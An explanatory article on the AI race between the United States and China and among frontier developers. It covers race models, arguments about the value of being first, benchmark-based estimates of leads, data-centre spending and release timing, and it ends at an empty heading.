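# The AI race between countries and companies: its effects on diplomacy, jobs and safety

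## What an AI race is and who takes part

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. A few American companies build the strongest systems, and a group of Chinese companies follows some months behind. The American and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national goal. Analysts began to write about a race in the mid-2010s, and the competition intensified after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Estimates of American investment in AI for 2026 exceed $700 billion. People disagree about how the rivalry affects diplomacy, jobs and the care that developers take, and about whether "race" is the right word for it.

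### Three conditions

A competition is a race when three conditions hold:

1. Several actors want the same thing.
2. The reward depends on the order in which they arrive, or on who is ahead.
3. Each of them can go faster, at a cost.

The second condition matters most. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that companies will probably start to race one another if they value second place less than first, and third less than second, because whoever develops the technology first gains the most.

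A little algebra shows what drives the speed. Take two companies, and let $V_1$ be what a company gets for arriving first and $V_2$ what it gets for arriving second. Hold the rival's speed fixed. A company that works at speed $s$ arrives first with probability $p(s)$ and pays a cost $c(s)$, so it can expect

$$p(s)\,V_1 + (1-p(s))\,V_2 - c(s).$$

Going slightly faster is worthwhile whenever the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place, exceeds the extra cost, or $p'(s)\,(V_1 - V_2) > c'(s)$. Because only the difference in value counts, a technology could be worth trillions to everyone who has it and still give nobody a reason to race, if whoever comes second gets the same trillions.

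Competitors can meet the third condition in different ways, such as by spending money or accepting danger. In the early economic models that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) surveys, such as those of Loury (1979) and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), a firm chooses how much to invest in research, and the investment determines its speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a race for AI supremacy, developers must complete a fixed number of steps. Each developer moves at its own speed, and those who skip precautions to go faster risk a disaster that wipes out what they have earned so far. Most of the worry about an AI race concerns danger, but the definition does not require carelessness, since a developer can also speed up by buying more chips.

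Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may turn into a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another without ever reaching an end point. They would still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

### Markets, patents and armies

Ordinary market competition has no finish line either, but a company's reward depends on what it offers and at what price. A bakery that opened second can still win customers with better bread. A perpetual race differs because being ahead now brings later advantages, such as users who find it tiresome to switch or first pick of scarce engineers.

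A patent race has only one legal winner, so the value of second place, $V_2$, falls close to zero and the gap between first and second place is as wide as it can be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the patent-race models of the 1970s and 1980s and adds the hazard externality, which is the risk that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore does not take into account. In an arms race, states build forces against each other. When one side gains security, the other tends to lose it, and the contest can continue as long as both can pay for it.

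Two drug firms that seek the same patent are the clearest example of a race because they meet all three conditions. Yet such a race can still produce tolerably safe products. Askell and colleagues ask why firms in such industries do not drop safety work to save time, and their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive.

It is harder to say whether two companies with rival chatbots are in a race. They want the same users, staff and chips, and each can release sooner by testing less, but it is less clear whether it matters who releases first. The first company gets early access to data and talent, and keeps users who find it hard to switch. The second can copy the first one's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. Askell and colleagues cite management researchers who argue that the latecomer's advantages are often larger.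 Still, a company that believes it matters who releases first will act as if it is in a race, even if that belief is wrong. After OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, for example, Google DeepMind hurried out models of its own.

Two states that build military AI are in an arms race. The advantage goes to whichever is ahead when a conflict comes, and an early start in peacetime may be worth nothing by then. The American defence department's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race narrative.

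By this test, countries that adopted electricity were not in a race. One country's electrified factories took nothing from its neighbours, and a country that electrified ten years late got much the same electricity. According to Transformer, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. The claim that there is no real AI race relies heavily on this comparison.

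AI probably contains some of each case. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between the United States and China. One is the race to innovate, which many in Washington picture as a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could think better than the smartest humans. Others include the races to bring AI into the security services, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. By the three conditions, AI in the security services looks like an arms race, and AI in the economy looks a good deal like electrification. The contest to shape the world's technology is a race only if early suppliers lock their customers in.

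### The technical terms

In *training*, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, and its maker is a frontier developer. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. *Alignment* is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In a *company safety framework*, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which precautions it will take if a model has them.

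### The participants in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. They compete with Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which is SpaceX's AI division. Microsoft has also invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them.

The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu and Tencent. Many of them release open weights. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes companies that are short of chips and capital and have focused on efficiency and wide adoption. Downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on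 Qwen. A company that gives its weights away may still be racing to make the model that others build on, though it is not trying to be the only one with the capability.

Chan says that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at AGI. The national "AI Plus" initiative promotes these practical uses. But he also describes a "Manhattan Project-like" Chinese programme to make advanced chips domestically, and a long-standing effort by the military and security agencies to use AI. A government can therefore compete intensely in one AI race without taking part in another. In the plan described below, the American government says its goal is dominance. Britain, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea and members of the European Union also have AI strategies, though none of them has led the race.

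Chipmakers have a different interest from the developers they supply. The American company Nvidia sells the leading AI chips and gains from every additional buyer, whoever is ahead in the race. Before 2023, it held at least 90% of the Chinese market. Chan reports that by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of that market, with about half of them coming from Huawei and some of the rest from Cambricon. American export controls caused much of this shift.

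The cloud companies own the data centres. In April 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. By comparison, Alibaba's plan was to spend about $53 billion over three years. Several firms appear on more than one of these lists. Google, and Alibaba in China, both build frontier models and rent out computing power, so it is often impossible to tell which competition a data centre belongs to.

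### From the 2017 plan to the present

The rivalries between companies and between states developed together, and each has been used to justify the other. In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

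Government action then began to shape the companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which pushed Chinese developers towards cheaper methods and Huawei's hardware. ChatGPT's release a month later started the competition in chatbots. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with open weights that could work through problems step by step. The same day, his first back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. He argued that the order had restricted American companies without regard to whether China would accept the same limits.

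OpenAI (2025) set out the full argument that March, in its advice to the government on a national AI plan. It wrote that R1 showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It argued that state laws slow only the American side, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Washington should therefore shield developers from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, and in return the companies would voluntarily cooperate with federal testing. The point is serious, because a rule that binds only one competitor does slow it down, but the case depends on how much. OpenAI also cited China when it asked for looser copyright rules and faster construction of data centres, which makes it harder to believe that the threat was the real reason for each request.

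The plan appeared in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the statement that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It has three pillars:

- Under innovation, the administration promises to remove regulation, encourage open-weight models and speed up the use of AI in government and the military. It also lists research on making models more controllable and easier to interpret.
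- Under infrastructure come faster permits, a larger electricity grid and domestic chip factories.
- Under diplomacy and security, the United States is to export its AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international bodies and enforce chip controls more strictly.

Under the full text, federal agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, which is close to what OpenAI had wanted. That does not show who persuaded whom, because OpenAI had opened its letter with a line from Trump's January order about American dominance and so was partly repeating the administration's words.

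In the plan, winning means having the largest AI ecosystem and so setting the world's standards. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for "dominance" in public and asking allies to depend on American technology. People who talk of winning also disagree about which policies should follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tight chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

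In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal authorities to challenge certain state AI laws. Two months later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The complaint was commercial, but Anthropic added that foreign laboratories could pass the copied abilities to their armed forces and intelligence services. In April the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan, who testified, agreed that the copying was serious but said it could not fully explain Chinese progress, much of which came from original research.

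The two governments have since begun to talk while they compete. CBS News reported that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in the autumn to set up a channel on AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Euronews reported that in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two men met in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reported (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

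## What being first is thought to be worth

People disagree about the AI race largely because they disagree about the prize, meaning what a company or state gains by being first rather than arriving at the same time as its rivals. President Trump rates the prize as high as possible: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Formal models often reduce the prize to a single number. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. But those who want to be first may want quite different things: paying customers, power over other states, or AI that speeds up the building of better AI.

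### Customers and revenue

The company with the best model attracts customers, and their payments buy chips for the next model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also counts early access to data and talent, and argues that whoever reaches advanced capabilities first "may capture the entire market". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, counts revenue among the main American strengths and says that Chinese developers cannot pay for enough computing power.

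The expected benefits of being first depend on customers staying after a rival catches up. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a language model does not become much more useful when other people use it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch for a better price or more convenience. Open-weight models make it even harder for the leader to keep customers, because anyone with the hardware can use them to offer a competing service.

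Arbel and Tokson admit there are strong arguments on both sides. A business may find it hard to switch providers once it has given one company's AI agents access to its files and rebuilt its procedures around those agents. Still, the commercial benefit of being first is probably modest while several developers remain within months of each other.

### An advantage that rivals cannot undo

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination", according to Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The best-known case that AI could provide such a lead is *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists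 and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If a century of technological progress happens in a decade, a lead of two or three years would create the same gap. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by using better sensors to find its submarines, tiny drones to sabotage its missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

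The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that to escape retaliation, the leader needs either a first strike that destroys nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, and the rival can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and hide more weapons. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a desperate state from smuggling bombs in along drug-trafficking routes. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

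Fearon is convincing about the methods Aschenbrenner lists. He has less to say about those Aschenbrenner leaves unspecified, such as weapons based on science nobody has yet imagined. He replies that policy becomes hard to discuss if we can assume a future AI will have any power that physics allows. He also concedes that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons.

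A lead can be valuable without being decisive. In 2026 Anthropic argued for a more modest goal than Aschenbrenner's total dominance. It wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which would give them leverage over Beijing and time to set the rules for AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because the chip controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

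Anthropic also assumes that armies adopt AI quickly, and says a government could put a new capability into the field "in weeks, not years". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies have always spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a rival that is a year behind has plenty of time to catch up before the lead matters on a battlefield. Anthropic's timeline is more plausible for hacking, which needs no new factories, than for drone swarms.

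### AI that speeds up AI research

Both prizes would be larger if a small lead grew by itself. This could happen through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" then.

What exactly grows? Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them $T$ months behind, and capability doubles every $d$ months. At any moment the leader is then

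$$2^{T/d}$$

times as capable as the follower. When research speeds up, $d$ shrinks and the gap in capability widens. But the follower still reaches every level exactly $T$ months after the leader. For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader must have something that the follower lacks, or must use its temporary superiority to hold the follower back.

Anthropic says that compute is what allows a lead to grow. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". This is plausible, but it implies that a country with many more chips could pull ahead even if it started slightly later. The argument therefore supports chip controls better than it supports rushing.

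The value of being first also depends on AI taking over the parts of research that slow down the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models write more than 80% of the code it adds to its own systems, but are still much weaker than people at choosing which problems to work on. It adds that shortages of chips or electricity could stall progress. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish, as they usually do in technology, and the follower to catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves.

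Slow adoption is less of an obstacle here. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so the change took little more than a year. Few organisations are as eager to use AI as the companies that make it, but only those companies' adoption matters for this prize. One reader made a similar objection to Ding, writing that he had largely dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

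### The argument that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson conclude that the competition with China is not a race and is not worth running as one. Their case has six premises:

1. A race has a finish line, and AI development has none.
2. Knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often pulls its competitors along.
3. Customers switch too easily for any company or country to dominate the market for long.
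4. Self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential, and they probably are not.
5. Even very advanced AI might not neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, so the only lasting victory would be to conquer or cripple the rival.
6. Talk of a race makes each side fear the other and invest more, which creates the contest it claims to describe.

They accept that a lead in AI is worth having, but they think it is like a lead in any other global industry. In their view, governments should weigh it against safety risks and other drawbacks in the usual way.

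People who think a lead could be decisive can accept that the race has no finish line. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" wrongly suggests one, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. Such a contest still gives each side a reason to hurry.

Good evidence supports the premise about leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but competitors learned from its release in September 2024 that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to steal the key methods unless American laboratories improved their security, and Anthropic wants the government to stop rivals from distilling its models. Both think policy can slow the leaks, and Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be enough.

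Arbel and Tokson also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on skills that engineers cannot easily write down. Frontier AI runs on chips made with those lithography machines, so part of the American lead rests on knowledge that does not leak easily. Arbel and Tokson partly accept this when they say that a lasting lead may depend on chip design, lithography, data centres and power stations.

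Their argument is weakest on superintelligence. They grant that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous", but argue that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That may well be right, but it addresses the dangers of racing and leaves open how much being first would be worth. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and expects to control it can accept most of their premises and still want to be first.

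### Why states might not wait

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, whatever winning the race to AGI is really worth, key decision-makers seem to sincerely believe that the winner will decide the fate of humanity. It also argues that the competition raises investment above what it would otherwise be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) shows how such a belief could lead two states to deploy dangerous AI too early.

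Tan starts from the theory of real options, which treats the chance to invest later as valuable. A firm considering an expensive factory often does well to wait while the market is uncertain, because it could not get its money back if the news turned out badly. By this reasoning, everyone should be patient about developing a technology that might cause a catastrophe. But a state that has a rival may lose the prize if it waits.

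In the model, two states can deploy AGI. It is worth $V$ if it is safe, which has probability $\pi$. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state $D$. The leader pays $I$ to deploy, and the follower gets a share $S$ of the value. The leader's payoff $L$ and the follower's payoff $F$ are

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$L-F=(1-2S)\pi V-I.$$

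Both states suffer the catastrophe no matter which one deploys, so its size has no effect on whether a state would rather lead or follow.

If $I=1$, $\pi=0.5$, $D=10$ and $S=0$, so that the winner takes everything, leading beats following when $V$ exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when $V$ exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the *suicide region*. At $V=5$, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each state prefers to lead even though it expects a loss. If $D$ rises to 100, the upper threshold rises to 102 while the lower one stays at 2. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without deterring either state. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

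Each state has more reason to race if it believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose each puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50% and its rival's at 40%. With $D=10$, preventing what it believes would be a riskier deployment is worth 1 to each state, which offsets the full cost of investment. Each would then rather lead than follow for any positive $V$.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rival will deploy if this state does not. If both held back at $V=5$, each would get 0 rather than lose 3.5. The second is that the race is already under way. Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the states choose beforehand whether to race and mutual restraint can be stable.

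The other assumption is that the follower gets almost nothing. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 45%. Tan takes the near-zero share from the literature on superintelligence rather than deriving it, so his model shows what follows from a huge prize but gives no evidence that the prize is huge. If Arbel and Tokson are right that latecomers get nearly as much as leaders, the two states have little reason to pre-empt each other, provided they know it.

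### Two developers a month apart

Suppose one developer finishes a model on 1 March and a rival in another country finishes an equally good one on 1 April. How much does the second developer lose by finishing a month later?

Suppose one company launches a product in March and its rival launches a month later. If customers sign one-year contracts that come up for renewal evenly through the year, about a twelfth of the market chose a supplier in March. The two companies might have split those customers if they had launched together, so the later one has lost about 4% of the market for a year. If customers pay by the month, it has lost little more than March's sales.

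The military loss is also small in most respects. At Aschenbrenner's pace, a one-month lead is worth somewhat more than ten months of ordinary progress, which is far less than the gap in the Gulf War, and the second country's nuclear weapons still work. Hacking is the exception. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A state that had such a model to itself for a month could use flaws like these to enter its rival's networks and leave hidden access that lasts long after the rival has caught up.

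If AI is speeding up AI research, the second developer's loss from finishing a month later depends on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic says that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, when the second developer finishes, the first developer's systems can handle tasks about 19% longer, which most customers and generals might not notice. If capability doubled every week, the first developer would be about twenty times as capable when the second finished on 1 April. The second would still reach that level a month later, unless the first had used its month's lead to stop it.

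## How large the leads are and how rivalry changes the speed of development

A month's lead may matter little or a great deal. Nobody can observe how long a rival will need to catch up until it does, so analysts estimate leads from current test scores, how long the follower took to match an older model, or how many chips each side has.

### From scores to months

A single test is a poor yardstick, because models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests, known as benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

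$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b\,(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $a_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A gap in points means little until we know how fast the frontier moves. According to Epoch AI, it has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. Dividing the gap by the monthly gain turns points into months. At the end of August 2026 the best American score was 162.48, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the best Chinese score was 157.33, for Moonshot's Kimi K3:

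$$\frac{162.48-157.33}{1.17}\approx 4.4\ \text{months}.$$

This figure is rough, partly because the 90% confidence intervals of the two scores just overlap. It also depends on the assumed pace of progress. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for earlier, non-reasoning models, the same gap would equal ten months of progress.

The second method needs no assumption about pace. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last time the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55, on 5 March 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the delay was again 4.4 months. But if Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as GPT-5.4 Pro's equal. Epoch AI would then have measured the delay from the next American record, on 23 April, and found it to be 2.8 months.

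The two methods can give very different results. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year, yet Epoch AI puts the average delay at four months. A follower can match the leader's score from four months ago and still be many points behind if the leader has improved sharply since then. Neither number is wrong, but neither is quite the lead as defined here, since the follower may not make the same gains at the leader's pace.

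Compute gives an earlier signal, because a developer needs chips before it can train a model. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that Epoch's estimates of each developer's use do not yet cover the Chinese companies.

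Using more computation does not reliably produce a better model. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 120 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only about two points lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the computation. Epoch calls its figures for the two American models speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to change this conclusion. Investment is an even rougher guide to model quality. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives private AI investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The American figure is 23 times as large, but the two countries' best models are months apart.

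### Models that outsiders cannot test

All published estimates of a lead depend on what companies choose to release. OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the release date leaves out almost four months, though the released version may have differed from the one first shown. More recently, Anthropic did not offer its Mythos Preview model broadly. TheWhiteBox's *China's first frontier model* reports Epoch's finding that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of hacking ability.

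If American companies hold back strong models while Chinese companies release theirs immediately, public scores understate the American lead. A Chinese developer could also have a better model that it hasn't released. Outsiders have even less evidence about that, but companies that give away their weights to win users have little reason to keep their best models private for long.

### The gaps in 2026

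The table applies the division above to the best model that each developer had on Epoch's list at the end of August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
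| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |

On this index, the American lead came from only two companies. Google, xAI and Meta were level with the better Chinese developers. The top two were too close to rank, and first place is not secure. The company holding the record has changed 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia's count using Epoch's data.

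The ranking below the leaders depends on which tests are used. In early September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) also had Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but it put Meta third and Google seventh, behind Moonshot and Z.ai. Days later it reported a tie for first place between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53 on its index. It had revised the index in between, and Astra's lead over OpenAI's previous model went from 4 points to 6.

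Epoch found that China lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's evaluation centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). That fits Epoch's data, in which the model scored just below GPT-5, then eight and a half months old. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that, in hacking skills alone, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

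On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

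The American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks a week after its release and found a wide gap. CAISI reports that in a simulated break-in with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Axios was therefore right about the answers people like to read but wrong about long, difficult tasks. Performance on those tasks probably matters more for the military and research advantages that make people want to be first.

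The gap may have grown since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. Forecasters at Sentinel give a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. OpenAI passed that mark in April 2026, so their forecast implies a 27% chance of a delay of ten months or more.

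### Spending on data centres

Rivalry can speed up AI development by making companies spend more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* listed their plans for 2026 as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

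Customer demand explains much of the investment in data centres. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Even a company with no rivals would build data centres if its sales grew this fast. The leading companies also don't get most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide.

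Rivalry better explains the timing. A company without competitors could wait for firm orders before building, because, as Tan argues, waiting has value when an investment is irreversible. With competitors, a company that waits may have no capacity to sell when the orders come. Nobody has measured how much of the $740 billion reflects the fear of lacking capacity. The revenue figures suggest that it is the smaller part, though revenue grew from a much smaller base than spending did.

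Competition also leaves developers with less to spend on the next round of chips. Todd notes that fierce competition from open-source models probably keeps prices below what the models are worth to customers.

### Earlier and more frequent releases

GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch's index for almost a year, from March 2023 to the end of February 2024, a run that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. New leaders now appear every few weeks. Epoch's release dates allow a simple comparison:

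| Period | Average time between record scores | Average gain per record | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 66 days | 2.7 points | 15 points |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 15 points |

Companies set records 50% more often in the second period, but each was a smaller improvement, and the frontier advanced no faster.

Rivalry seems to explain some of the shift to smaller, more frequent releases. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On 9 July OpenAI and Meta both released new models, one day after xAI. Companies that ignored each other would be unlikely to keep choosing the same week. Technical change may matter too, since developers can now improve a model with further training instead of starting from scratch. In either case, shorter intervals between releases are weak evidence of faster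 development. They are better evidence that companies have less time to test a model between finishing it and selling it.

### Copying and secrecy

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began growing 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A new method caused the speedup, and a company with no rivals might have found it just as soon.

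Rivalry spread the method behind reasoning models. Just over five months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 already scored four points higher than that preview. Without competitors, a company that had heard the method worked could have taken longer to adopt it.

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the charge. The weakness could fit the charge if copying a model's answers passes on its general knowledge better than its skill at long tasks. But a model would show the same weakness if its developer had spent less on training it for cyberattacks.

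The leaders respond by publishing less, which slows everyone else. Each laboratory has to rediscover what another already knows, including which ideas failed. The delay is hard to estimate because outsiders can't see what the laboratories keep secret. The five-month gap for reasoning models suggests that big ideas spread quickly once a product shows they work. Smaller training tricks may stay hidden for longer.

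### AI that helps to build AI

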